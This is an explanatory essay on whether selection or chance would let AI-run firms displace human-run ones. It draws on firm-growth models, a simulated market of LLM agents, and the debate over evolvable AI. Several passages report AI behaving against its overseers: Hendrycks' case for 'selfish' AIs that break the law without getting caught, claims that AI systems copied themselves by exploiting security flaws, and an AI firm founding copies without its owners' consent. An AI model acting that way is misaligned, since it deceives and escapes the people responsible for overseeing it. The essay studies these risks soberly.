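The oldest model is Robert Gibrat's, from 1931. In this model, every firm draws its growth rate from the same distribution, whatever its size or management. Suppose 1,000 firms start out equal, and each year every firm has an even chance of growing or shrinking by 20%. After twenty years, the typical firm is a third smaller than it began, because a rise and a fall of 20% leave it 4% down. But through luck alone, about 21 firms are at least five times their original size, and together they have about an eighth of all the business.

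As Gibrat's law predicts, average growth hardly depends on firm size, and measured differences between firms explain little of the variation in growth. But very high and very low growth rates are more common than the simple model implies, and large firms' growth varies less than small firms' does. Later versions of the model account for both patterns without assuming that some firms are better run. Still, some of the variation that researchers can't explain may come from good decisions that no data set records, rather than from chance.

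Daniel Levinthal used chance to explain why the risk of failure first rises and then falls as firms get older. In his 1991 model, each firm starts with a stock of resources that changes at random from year to year, and it closes when the stock runs out. Few firms fail at first, because losing the initial stock takes time. Later, the unlucky firms have closed and the survivors mostly have large reserves, so old firms are safer even though none of them has learned anything. The low failure rate of long-established human-run firms is therefore weak evidence that they are better managed than new AI-run ones.

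*Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (Denrell, 2004) shows that chance can also produce lasting differences in profit. If luck accumulates, a firm that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead, because later luck is as likely to extend its lead as to reduce it. Suppose an AI-run firm and a human-run firm are equally good, and each adds its yearly gains and losses to its reserves. There is a 35% chance that the same firm will have the larger reserves at the end of every one of the next ten years, and a 6% chance that each will lead in exactly five.

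Early luck lasts even longer when founders copy whatever is already common. Suppose a new industry starts with one AI-run firm and one human-run firm. If no firm closes and each new founder copies an existing firm at random, then by the time there are 100 firms, the number of AI-run ones is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 99. As the industry grows, each new firm changes the AI-run share less, so the share settles near the level set by early luck.

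Kaufman, a political scientist, made a broader case for chance in *Time, Chance, and Organizations* (1985). In David Rosenbloom of American University's summary, Kaufman saw randomness rather than rationality as the key to whether organisations survive. This is hard to reconcile with Syverson's evidence that more productive plants are more likely to survive. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that ability improves a firm's odds but luck often decides what happens to any particular firm.

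*How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, 2012) compared the number of US companies that stayed near the top between 1965 and 2008 with the number expected from chance alone. There were more lasting winners than chance predicts, so some companies probably had a real advantage. But chance also produced enough apparent winners to fool many observers. A few years of high profits at one AI-run company would therefore be weak evidence that it had a real advantage.

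### How to tell an advantage from luck

Comparing only the survivors can make firms with more variable profits look more profitable than they are. Suppose AI-run and human-run firms both break even on average and their profits follow bell curves, but luck typically moves a human-run firm's profit by $10,000 and an AI-run firm's by $30,000. Every firm that loses more than $10,000 closes. The surviving AI-run firms then earn about $18,000 on average, against $2,900 for the surviving human-run ones, although 37% of the AI-run firms have closed and only 16% of the human-run ones.

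Founders who copy the most profitable firms can mistake luck for quality. Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2026), in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*, model a population in which results reflect both inherited quality and luck, and only the individuals with the best results reproduce. Stricter selection speeds up improvement up to a point, then slows it, because the few at the very top are mostly lucky. The model is about biology, but someone who copied only the best performer among 1,000 AI-run shops would run the same risk, and copying the top fifty would be safer.

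Another approach is to work out what would happen without selection and look for departures from that. *The Birth-Death-Mutation process* (Maruvka, Kessler and Shnerb, 2010) proposes a standard model for this, in which groups gain and lose members at random and some new members start groups of their own. The model closely fits the sizes of Norwegian firms, measured by number of employees, without assuming that any firm is better than another. But a good fit doesn't rule out selection. If AI-run firms steadily replaced human-run firms of the same sizes, the distribution of sizes would not change. To detect displacement, researchers have to follow both kinds of firm over time.

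*Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drives of the institutional evolution* (Zhong, Frey and Hilbert, 2022) followed 14,859 organisations between 2014 and 2016, each a community of players of the video game Minecraft. Each community has its own server, where administrators install small programs that enforce rules. Some rules strengthen the administrators' control, while others help administrators inform players, help players talk to one another, or support trade and property.

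Zhong and colleagues used the Price equation and measured success by growth in membership. For each type of rule, they plotted the monthly change in its average share against how much that share varied between communities. Selection requires variation, so they took the slope of the line as the strength of selection. They took the intercept, the change that would remain with no variation, as the strength of "stochastic" forces.

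Selection favoured administrative rules (slope 0.117) and information rules (slope 0.147). The intercept for administrative rules was negative, so other forces were reducing their share at the same time. Neither selection nor other forces had a clear effect on rules about communication or trade.

The "stochastic" intercept covers more than chance, because it includes everything unrelated to membership growth, such as administrators' tastes and what they learn. Drift pushes a share up as often as down, so a consistent fall in administrative rules suggests that administrators had reasons to drop them. Among firms, this kind of change would count as conversion. The slope is also open to doubt, because growing communities may simply need more administration. Zhong and colleagues also left out about 70,000 servers that had lasted less than a month, which excluded many of the failures through which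 selection would work.

The Price equation also counts lucky growth as selection. The most direct way to tell luck from selection is to run the same competition many times and see whether the same type keeps winning. Nobody can do this with a real economy, but researchers can do it with simulated firms.

### A market run thirty times

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) describes such an experiment. Each run had 20 AI agents and lasted 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents got the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting the results. They all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task.

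Pilgrim and colleagues ran two kinds of market. In both, an agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. One market fined it 500 for a wrong answer. The other charged it 1 unit for every token it wrote and didn't penalise mistakes. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation.

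The agents received no feedback and did not know the payment rules or that they could go bankrupt, so they could not plan around either. Any adaptation had to come from which prompts survived and spread.

A third, neutral condition had no payments or bankruptcies. In each round, the experimenters removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. This kept variation and heredity but took away selection. They ran each condition ten times. These are the averages over the ten runs:

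| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The two markets consistently produced opposite kinds of agent from the same starting point. Every run with fines ended at least as accurate as every run with a charge per token. Late prompts in the market with fines included instructions to work step by step and check calculations, while one in the market with a charge per token began "You are a silent calculator".

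Accuracy collapsed in the second market although nothing there rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote less tended to make more mistakes, with a correlation of 0.82 between accuracy and tokens across all 1,751 agents. Charging for tokens therefore selected against accuracy as a side effect.

The rise from 38% to 67% without selection was not statistically significant after correcting for twelve comparisons (p = 0.117), but it is large. Drift could have produced it if a few runs were lucky. So could a bias in the rewriting, if the model tends to make prompts more elaborate and elaborate prompts lead to more careful work. Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out this bias. In the market with fines, accuracy rose by 57 points, but about half of that rise also appeared without selection, so looking only at that market would have overstated the effect of selection.

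Final accuracy was significantly higher in the market with fines than in the neutral condition, and significantly lower in the market that charged for tokens. Token use was also significantly lower in the market that charged for tokens. It was higher in the market with fines than in the neutral condition (443 against 383), but this difference could be due to chance. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute only the other three changes to selection.

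Drift shows up in the agents' family trees. With no selection, chance alone reduced the 20 original lineages to an average of 6.7 after 25 rounds, and the largest made up 32% of the agents. The market that charged for tokens replaced agents at almost the same rate, about two per round, but ended with an average of 1.3 lineages, and the largest made up 93% of the agents. In eight of its ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

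Because so many agents in a run were relatives, Pilgrim and colleagues counted each run as one observation rather than 20. Studies of AI-run firms would need a similar precaution if many of the firms used the same model and instructions.

Selection was unusually strong in this experiment. The average agent lost over 200 units a round at the start of either market, enough to bankrupt it within about five rounds. Real businesses rarely fail that predictably. The agents also didn't trade, set prices or compete for customers, and none of their rivals were people. The experiment shows that market rules can shape a population of AI agents in a few dozen rounds, but it doesn't show whether AI-run firms would beat human-run ones. Adding human-run businesses to the same design could test that.

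### Conditions that favour selection or drift

Selection is more likely to decide between AI-run and human-run organisations when:

- the number of firms multiplied by the advantage per firm lifetime is well above 1, and no single firm dominates the market
- founders keep making new attempts, so that one unlucky start doesn't settle the matter
- AI-run firms use different models and suppliers, so that their failures are mostly unrelated
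- firms make many small bets with quick results, as traders do, which gives luck time to average out
- founders copy a broad group of successful firms and judge them on several years of results.

Drift is more likely to decide when:

- AI-run firms are so few that a handful of closures would remove them
- the market is small or new, and later founders copy whatever is already common
- one fault, price rise or legal ruling could close most firms of one type at once
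- the two forms perform almost equally well.

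## Can organisations copy what makes them succeed?

In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, an agent's whole way of working fitted into its system prompt, so a profitable agent could pass most of it on. A profitable restaurant has no equivalent of that prompt. If its owner opens another with a different chef and manager, the new one may do no better than average. In that case, competition would still favour the original restaurant, but it wouldn't make later restaurants better.

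Suppose the weakest firms close in each round of competition, which puts the survivors' average productivity 5 points above that of the firms that entered the round. New firms copy the survivors and keep a fraction h of the survivors' lead over an ordinary firm. If the average lead is x before a round, it is h × (x + 5) afterwards, so it levels off at 5h/(1 − h). The limit is 5 points when copies keep half of the lead, and 20 points when they keep 80%. At 99% it is 495 points, though getting close to that would take hundreds of rounds.

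### Why corporations may barely evolve

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, argued that corporations undergo selection but hardly evolve. He was responding to the claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. He accepted that there would be some pressure and asked how strong it would be.

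His main objection is that corporations can't copy themselves accurately. Much of a corporation's character comes from its senior officers, and a chief executive can't be duplicated. DNA, by contrast, passes from one generation to the next with about one error per 100 million bases. If a firm's descendants barely resemble it after four generations, the effects of selection can build up over four generations at most.

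Corporations have also gone through few generations; Yudkowsky thought ten at most. A gene with a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread, which matches the standard formula 2 × ln(N)/s for a population of 100,000. Selection can build reliably on that gene only after it has spread.

He also requires a trait to stay linked to success for many generations, but the link may not last among firms. For example, a large stock of goods helps a shop during a shortage and hurts it in the next slump.

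Yudkowsky concluded that people, not selection, produce the complex features of corporations. He measured the information selection provides in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. If half of all firms fail in each generation, selection provides one bit per generation, so ten generations could pick out one design from about a thousand. A complex feature takes hundreds of bits to specify, which would require hundreds of generations of selection.

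### How much heredity displacement needs

Yudkowsky asked whether selection could build something complex, but displacement requires much less. One commenter on his essay pointed out that a single step of selection can have dramatic results, as when a self-replicating machine's off-switch fails. The machine becomes no more complex, but its descendants spread because they never stop copying themselves.

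Being AI-run is a similarly simple trait. Suppose AI-run firms leave r times as many copies as human-run firms do, and a fraction h of those copies are also AI-run, while the rest bring in human managers. Human-run firms leave only human-run copies. While AI-run firms are rare, their share grows only if r × h is above 1. If AI-run firms leave 10% more copies (r = 1.1), h must be above about 0.91. Even then, the AI-run share levels off at (rh − 1)/(r − 1), which is 45% when h is 0.95 and 89% when h is 0.99.

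A new branch of an AI-run firm would have little reason to hire human managers, so h could easily be high enough. Passing on AI management is much easier than copying whatever made a particular firm good. AI-run firms could displace human-run ones without getting any better from one generation to the next, as long as they started with an advantage and kept it.

Other commenters disagreed with Yudkowsky about where to look for heredity. Firms pass on employees, methods, documents and software, some of them digital. Successful ideas can also spread without one firm giving rise to another. One commenter cited the economist Eric Beinhocker, who argued in *The Origin of Wealth* that selection acts on business plans, broadly defined, rather than on corporations. Another doubted that people copy such plans accurately, because they understand the same idea differently.

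### Routines

In Nelson and Winter's more detailed account, firms pass on routines, which do for them roughly what genes do for organisms. A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as restocking shelves or deciding when to cut a price. It can outlast the people who perform it, because a new employee learns the job from colleagues who already know their own parts.

Much of a routine is never written down. A firm that opens a second plant can send experienced staff and compare the new plant with the working original, while a rival sees only the product and has to guess the rest. Copies inside a firm are therefore usually more accurate than copies by competitors. Nelson and Winter called their theory Lamarckian because firms keep the improvements they make to their routines, much as the biologist Lamarck believed that organisms pass on what they acquire during their lives.

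Syverson's plants kept 60% to 80% of a productivity lead from one year to the next, which gives a rough idea of how well firms preserve what they do. If h in the example above were in that range, with one round a year, selection could never raise the lead beyond 1.5 to 4 times a single year's gain. True heredity is probably higher, since part of the lead was luck and part disappears because rivals catch up.

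### Copying a whole firm

AI staff could remove much of the difficulty of copying. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel describes firms in which AI does every job, including the chief executive's. He assumes AI that can do almost anything a person can, and is only 25% sure that his description is roughly right.

He starts with the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why an exceptional corporation doesn't clone itself and take over every market. Branwen's answer was that a corporation can't copy its people the way it can copy software. A firm with one outstanding AI engineer could run a thousand copies of it for the cost of the computing, each with the original's judgement and unwritten knowledge. The firm would pay for the training only once, whereas a human firm pays to train every specialist. If an AI system cost $10 million to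 train as a tax specialist, training would cost $10,000 per copy across 1,000 copies and $100 per copy across 100,000.

Patel expects firms to copy whole teams too. Some small groups work unusually well together, and their members rarely repeat that success separately. With AI staff, a firm could assign the same team to a thousand projects. It could also fund copies of its best founder to start firms in different industries, then use the most successful firms as templates for more. Firms would then reproduce, and the accuracy of the copying would be much closer to that of DNA replication than to that of a human spin-off.

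Copies could also pool what they learn. A chief executive today relies on summaries written from other summaries. Patel imagines a central AI that sends out specialised copies, collects what each has learned and adds it to the next copies. An improvement discovered by one copy could reach every branch within a day.

Patel doesn't discuss closing firms, but selection needs that as well, because failures free up customers and capital for new firms. The owner of an online AI-run business could close it in an afternoon, with no staff to dismiss, and keep the files in case conditions improved. (A shop with staff and a long lease, like Andon Labs' in San Francisco, is slower to close.)

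If firms opened and closed faster, there would be more generations. When firms last ten years, a century contains ten generations. Businesses that ran for 77 hours, like those in Andon Labs' trial, could go through more than 100 generations in a year. But three days is too short to tell a good business from a lucky one, so a founder who copied the winners would often copy the wrong thing. Running each business for longer gives better information about which businesses to copy, but fewer generations.

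### What a copy leaves behind

A firm that copied a rival's staff perfectly would still lack the rival's data and intellectual property. Patel expects both to become more valuable once anyone can copy labour. For example, General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or run AI engineers who were just as good, but it would not have Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving used to train it.

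Some assets pass to a firm's own branches but not to its imitators.

| | New branch of the same firm | Rival's imitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skills of the AI staff | Yes | Yes, if it can rent the same model |
| Instructions and working notes | Yes | Only through a leak |
| Customer and production data | Yes | No |
| Brand and reputation | Mostly | No |
| Contracts and licences | Sometimes | No |
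| Location and local customers | No | No |

Copying therefore matters more in some industries than in others. The skill of the staff may account for most of a tax advice firm's success, while a corner shop may depend more on its location. If an AI-run shop did well because it was beside a railway station, copies of its manager running shops elsewhere would not have that advantage.

Two of Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses in Andon Labs' trial brought in nearly all of its revenue. All five had the same model and starting money, so the differences must have come from the products, the customers or luck. Using the same model would therefore not be enough for founders to repeat the better results.

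### When rivals copy too

Selection has little effect when rivals can easily copy a successful firm, because copying makes firms more alike. Yudkowsky notes that selection on a trait weakens as variation in the trait shrinks, however closely the trait correlates with success. If every firm in an industry rents the same AI model on the same terms, even an excellent model gives none of them an advantage over the others.

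According to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, for example, people abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser as it became slow and incompatible with many websites. Microsoft then moved to Edge, a browser built on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's design spread to a competitor without Microsoft leaving the market.

Whether copying protects human-run firms from displacement depends on what they copy. If an AI-run shop succeeds because it cuts the price of bread at 4 p.m., a human-run shop can do the same and stay human-run. If it succeeds because AI managers are cheap, a rival can match it only by using AI managers too, which converts the rival into an AI-run firm.

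Rivals don't always copy even when they can. One of Yudkowsky's commenters described efforts from the 1930s to the mid-1980s to persuade American manufacturers to use statistical quality control, a way of finding faults by measuring variation in production. Few companies adopted it. Renting an AI model is simpler than retraining a factory's workers, though reorganising a firm around the model may not be.

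### Selection, learning and search

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model how quickly a population adjusts when it can learn as well as undergo selection. Applied to firms, the model has two products, only one of which sells in any period. Firms that chose the right product multiply by the same factor, while the others close. If the first product sells with probability p, and a family of firms puts a fraction f of its members into it, the family's average growth rate is

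log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

where m is the number of copies each successful firm leaves. The best choice is f = p. A family that puts every firm into the likelier product will sooner or later lose them all. The growth that a family gives up by choosing some other f is

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose p changes permanently from 0.5 to 0.8. One family, with 1% of the firms, already splits 80 to 20. The other firms belong to a family that still splits 50 to 50 and loses 0.193 in growth per generation.

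In Darwinian evolution, as Lo and Zhao define it, neither family changes its behaviour. The better family outgrows the other but takes about 24 generations to reach half the population, and would take about 72 if it started at one in a million. Lo and Zhao call this delay the "seed penalty".

In Lamarckian evolution, lagging firms also learn. In each generation they close a fraction λ of the gap between their behaviour and the best behaviour, and pass the improvement on. There is no seed penalty, because improvement doesn't depend on better firms replacing the lagging ones.

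In agent-directed evolution, firms try several changes, keep the best and then learn from it as before. The benefit depends on how many changes they try and how much of the gap a single change can close. The table assumes that λ is 0.3 and that one change can close at most half of the gap.

| How firms adapt | Generations to recover 99% of the lost growth |
| --- | --- |
| Darwinian | About 36 |
| Lamarckian | 7 |
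| Agent-directed, one change tried per generation | About 4 |
| Agent-directed, very many changes tried | 3 |

Learning speeds up adaptation but almost stops displacement. In the Lamarckian case, the family that started with the right behaviour grows on average from 1% of the population to only about 1.5%, because the others soon catch up. Even when λ is 0.1, its share reaches only about 3%. The other families then learn fast enough to survive, but so slowly that in the long run the population approaches the best behaviour more slowly than it would have through selection alone.

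The same would be true of AI-run and human-run firms if human-run firms could learn, quickly enough and without handing over their decisions, whatever made their rivals successful. An AI-run firm that tested a thousand prices overnight might have changed its prices again by the time people had copied last month's. The model leaves out this problem because it assumes that the best behaviour changes only once.

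It also assumes that every attempted change goes in the right direction. Lo and Zhao relax this assumption by letting firms judge changes against the wrong target. More search then leads firms to the wrong behaviour faster. For example, a founder who copied whichever of Fable's businesses had the highest revenue could end up with many firms that lose money. Bankruptcies would eventually correct the mistake, but Lo and Zhao warn that this may be slow.

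### Natural selection or breeding?

Philosophers and biologists disagree about whether the evolution of AI is Darwinian, and the answer affects what AI-run firms might become. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AI development will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. He expects customers to adapt AI systems to different uses, which creates variation, and some systems to spread more than others. He counts the reuse of an earlier design and data as heredity, which he calls retention, even when developers train a model from scratch.

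Hendrycks expects competition to favour "selfish" AI agents, whose behaviour spreads their own traits at the expense of others, intentionally or not. For example, one company might tell its AI not to get caught breaking the law, while a rival tells its AI never to break it. The first AI has more options, so he expects it to do better and other companies to copy it.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which populations can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, such as how accurately traits are copied and whether they pass only from parents to offspring. Empires are a marginal case, because they grow and decline at different rates but have no clear offspring. AI systems and companies borrow from their competitors, so their traits don't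 come only from parents, which weakens natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich argue that who controls reproduction matters most. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, but breeders made many of them docile by choosing which ones reproduced. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal AI. But selection doesn't favour selfishness by default when customers and regulators want something else. Boudry and Friederich give the example of airlines, which competed fiercely but became safer because passengers avoid those that crash.

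Their argument is strongest for traits customers can observe. Passengers hear about crashes, but few customers would know if a supplier's AI had broken the law to save money. Breeders can also get unintended traits along with the one they select for, as when Pilgrim and colleagues' charge for tokens made agents less accurate.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about evolvable AI in 2026. In their paper's abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they define it as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without human control. Tierra, a program in which small pieces of code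 copy themselves and compete for memory, is an ecosystem in this sense, and parasites evolved in it without anyone designing them.

Müller and colleagues think some AI research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Their example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model produce a modified version and tests the result. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce.

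Müller and colleagues also object to the comparison with farm animals, since breeders didn't select cattle for intelligence. AI developers do select for intelligence, which narrows the gap in ability that lets people stay in control. Boudry replies that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is weak evidence about AI systems that manage money and hire staff.

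The two sides also disagree about what happens when thousands of people copy and modify AI systems for their own purposes. Müller and colleagues compare this to an ecology, because nobody is in charge. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which many farmers produced a wide variety of crops without a central plan. In a market of AI-run firms, the many breeders would be investors, who choose which firms to fund, and customers, who choose which to buy from. The overall result might be one that neither group wants.

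Boudry's letter and a reply to it appeared together in the same journal as the original paper. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, in some cases by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They admit this isn't yet evolution but say it could lead to the ecosystem scenario, and they want regulators to act before the danger is certain.

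In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders have always judged animals by outward traits, and that excessive caution also does harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. Yet he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how close such agents are to existing. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that regulators measure how far a system and its surroundings have acquired the means to evolve, because regulators can't enforce a distinction between breeder and ecosystem without a test for it.

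A useful test of human control over firms would be who decides to start new ones. An AI-run firm that used its profits to start modified copies of itself without asking its owners would be outside human control in Boudry and Friederich's sense. None of the businesses in the recent trials did this.

AI-run firms could still displace human-run ones even if people controlled the founding of new firms. Boudry and Friederich note that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of total mammal mass. Livestock displaced wild mammals even though people controlled the livestock's breeding. Owners could similarly replace human-run firms with AI-run ones without any AI system reproducing on its own.

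## What does competition between groups select for?

Firms compete with one another, and so do the people within each firm. A salesperson who hides leads from colleagues may win the annual bonus even though the firm loses business. Hiding leads could then spread within every firm, even as firms whose staff share leads outgrow the rest. Anthropologists and biologists developed the theory of cultural group selection, which deals with such conflicts, to explain why people cooperate so much with strangers, which is rare among animals. The theory matters here because copies of one AI model have no bonuses to compete for unless someone offers them.

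### How a practice spreads between groups

Cultural group selection occurs when learned practices spread because the groups that have them last longer, grow faster or attract imitators. *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection* (Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, 2016) gives three conditions: groups must differ, the differences must be heritable, and they must affect which groups succeed. These are Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, applied to groups instead of individuals.

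A practice that helps its group can spread in three ways. Groups without it may fail or grow more slowly, lose people to groups that have it, or copy it.

The synthetic dye industry followed the first and last of these. The earliest firms were British, but German firms lobbied their provincial governments to support research chemists at universities. The German firms then hired the chemists' students and set up the first industrial research laboratories. By 1900 they dominated the world market. British and American companies copied the laboratories on a large scale only decades later. Laboratory experiments show the remaining route. In them, people readily leave groups that cannot punish free riders and join groups that can.

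Competition between groups can select for traits only if the groups stay different. Newcomers bring their old habits, which tends to make groups more alike, but they also learn local habits and risk punishment if they don't. In one Tanzanian village, members of the Sukuma made some of the most generous offers ever recorded in a standard bargaining experiment, while their Pimbwe neighbours made low ones.

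### The multi-level Price equation

The Price equation splits a change in an average into selection and change within lineages. If the lineages are groups, competition among a group's members falls into the second part. Applying the equation again inside each group gives the multi-level version, which Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, uses for organisations:

mean(w) × Δz = Cov(W, Z) + E(cov(w, z))

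Here z is 1 for a member who cooperates and 0 for one who doesn't, and w is the number of successors that member leaves, including people who copy the member's behaviour. W and Z are the averages of w and z within a group. The first term on the right is selection between groups. In the second term, cov(w, z) is the covariance among the members of one group, and E averages it over the groups, weighted by size. This form assumes that successors behave exactly like the members they replace.

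Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, one with 80% cooperators and the other with 20%. Everyone starts with a w of 1. Each member gains 0.5 times their group's share of cooperators, and each cooperator loses 0.1.

| | Cooperators before | Others before | Cooperators after | Others after | Cooperators' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group | 80 | 20 | 104 | 28 | 80% → 78.8% |
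| Second group | 20 | 80 | 20 | 88 | 20% → 18.5% |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 124 | 116 | 50% → 51.7% |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises overall, because the group with more cooperators grows by 32% and the other by 8%. After dividing by mean(w), which is 1.2, the between-group part is +0.030 and the within-group part is −0.013, so the overall share rises by 1.7 percentage points.

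The gain does not last if the groups stay as they are. The overall share of cooperators peaks at 59% after eight rounds. By then the first group makes up 84% of the population, so little competition between groups remains, and the share of cooperators inside that group is still falling. Cooperation keeps spreading only if something renews the differences between groups or stops cooperators from losing share within them.

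A rule can remove the disadvantage of cooperating within a group. If each group fined non-cooperators 0.1, cooperators would do as well as non-cooperators in the same group, and the within-group part would be zero. Cooperation would rise by 3.9 points in the first round, ignoring the resources used for enforcement.

The same algebra gives a general condition. Let F be the fraction of all the variation in cooperation that lies between groups. Cooperation spreads if

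benefit × F > cost

In the example, F is 0.36, so the left side is 0.18, which exceeds the cost of 0.1. If F were 0.01, the benefit would have to be over 100 times the cost. In surveys of beliefs and norms, F is above 0.01 for many kinds of group, from political parties to nations, and above 0.6 for a few traits. By this measure, cultural differences between neighbouring groups are roughly ten times as large as genetic ones. This is the main reason to think that group selection could work on culture even where it could hardly work on genes.

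### The case for group selection and its critics

Selection through the failure of whole groups seems to be slow. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) estimated from group extinction rates in Papua New Guinea that a practice that helped its group would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups in a region. Firms break up far more often than tribes do, as Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele point out in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, so selection between firms should be faster. But it can still be slow by business standards, as the rise of American chain stores shows.

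Richerson and colleagues made the broad case for cultural group selection in 2016, drawing on evidence from child development, language, warfare, business and religion. In their reply to commentators, they report that most accepted some role for it in human evolution, while some were much more sceptical. The evidence is strongest for lasting differences between groups. It is weaker on how much of human cooperation group selection explains, because few studies have compared its strength with that of rival processes.

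In *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, Smith (2020) agrees that cultural groups compete but questions how models of cultural group selection keep each group's behaviour stable. Many of these models assume that people conform to the norms around them and punish anyone who doesn't, whatever the norm is. According to Smith, people seem to judge norms and reshape them where they can, largely for their own benefit. Members usually do better when their group does, so self-interest can produce the same rules that group selection would. For example, a company might introduce profit sharing because its managers expect it to raise profits, even if no rival has failed without it.

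Smith also distinguishes two easily confused meanings of altruism. A weak altruist does worse than the selfish members of its group, but would do even worse if it turned selfish. A strong altruist would do better if it turned selfish.

In the example above, which it is depends on the size of the group. A cooperator in a group of n people gets back 0.5/n from the benefit they create. In a group of four, that is 0.125, more than the cost of 0.1, so cooperators gain even if the others don't cooperate. In a group of 100, it is only 0.005, so cooperating is strong altruism, which can spread only if cooperators end up together more often than by chance. A partner in a four-person law firm therefore needs much less encouragement to share clients than a salesperson in a large company.

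### Does competition between firms make people cooperate?

Francois and colleagues tested the theory on modern workers. If competition between groups sustains cooperation, people in more competitive industries should be more cooperative. They measured cooperativeness by answers to a standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted.

Francois and colleagues began with 614 workers in a 2004 US survey. They measured competition by the share of an industry's sales made by firms outside the top 50. Where that share was 50 percentage points higher, the proportion of workers who trusted others was almost 10 points higher, after allowing for personal and economic differences. But trusting people may choose different jobs, so the researchers looked for cases where competition changed.

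Starting in the 1970s, US states began to let banks from other states operate within their borders, at different times in different states. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Trust didn't change for the first three years after a state's reform. It then began to rise, and the estimated effect averages 1.6 percentage points a year. In German data that followed the same workers between 2003 and 2013, those who moved to more competitive industries became more trusting on average, and those who moved to less competitive ones became less trusting. Earlier gains in trust did not predict a move to a more competitive industry, which makes it less likely that trust caused the moves.

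Finally, they ran an experiment in Paris. In each of 19 rounds, two strangers got €10 each and chose how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it equally, so each euro a player put in returned only €0.75 to that player. Half of the players received their share only if their pair had put in at least as much as a randomly chosen rival pair.

| | No rival pair | Rival pair |
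| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical contribution, first round | About €2 | Just under €5 |
| Typical contribution, later rounds | Falls below €1 | Mostly above €6 |
| Players who said afterwards that people can be trusted | 51% | 67% |

The published version of the study, *The origins of human prosociality* (2018), presents these results as support for cultural group selection. They suggest that competition between groups raises trust, but they are weaker evidence of selection, because no pair in the experiment failed, recruited members or copied another pair. The players changed their behaviour because the payoffs had changed. If everyone else puts in €10, a player who does the same ends the round with €15, while one who holds back gets nothing from the pot and keeps at most €10. This is an example of Smith's objection, and in the terms used for firms, the change looks more like conversion than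 replacement.

The finding could still matter to human-run firms, because added competition from AI-run rivals might make their staff more willing to help one another. This effect would probably last only while the staff thought they could win. Giving nothing was also a stable outcome in the Paris game, and a pair that was sure to lose would have had no reason to contribute.

### Firms made of copies

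If a firm consists of AI copies that all behave the same way, there is no variation inside it, so the within-group term is zero and F is 1. Any practice that benefits the firm more than it costs can then spread. If one group in the earlier example consisted of copies that all cooperate and the other of copies that all don't, cooperation would rise from 50% to 58.3% in a single round, five times the gain in the mixed groups with the same costs and benefits.

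*Multilevel Selection Theory and Major Evolutionary Transitions* (Wilson, Van Vugt and O'Gorman, 2007) describes a group as becoming a higher-level organism when selection between groups outweighs selection within them. The cells of an animal's body, for example, nearly all carry the same genes, so they have little to gain at one another's expense. A firm of identical AI copies might be more like such a body than like a firm staffed by people.

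Using the same model doesn't guarantee this, because copies with different instructions can behave differently, and an owner can bring back internal competition by accident. If the owner kept the top-selling half of its sales agents and replaced the rest with copies of them, it would be selecting for agents that take their colleagues' customers, the same behaviour that damages human sales teams. Judging agents on the firm's total sales would avoid this but make it harder to tell which agents were any good.

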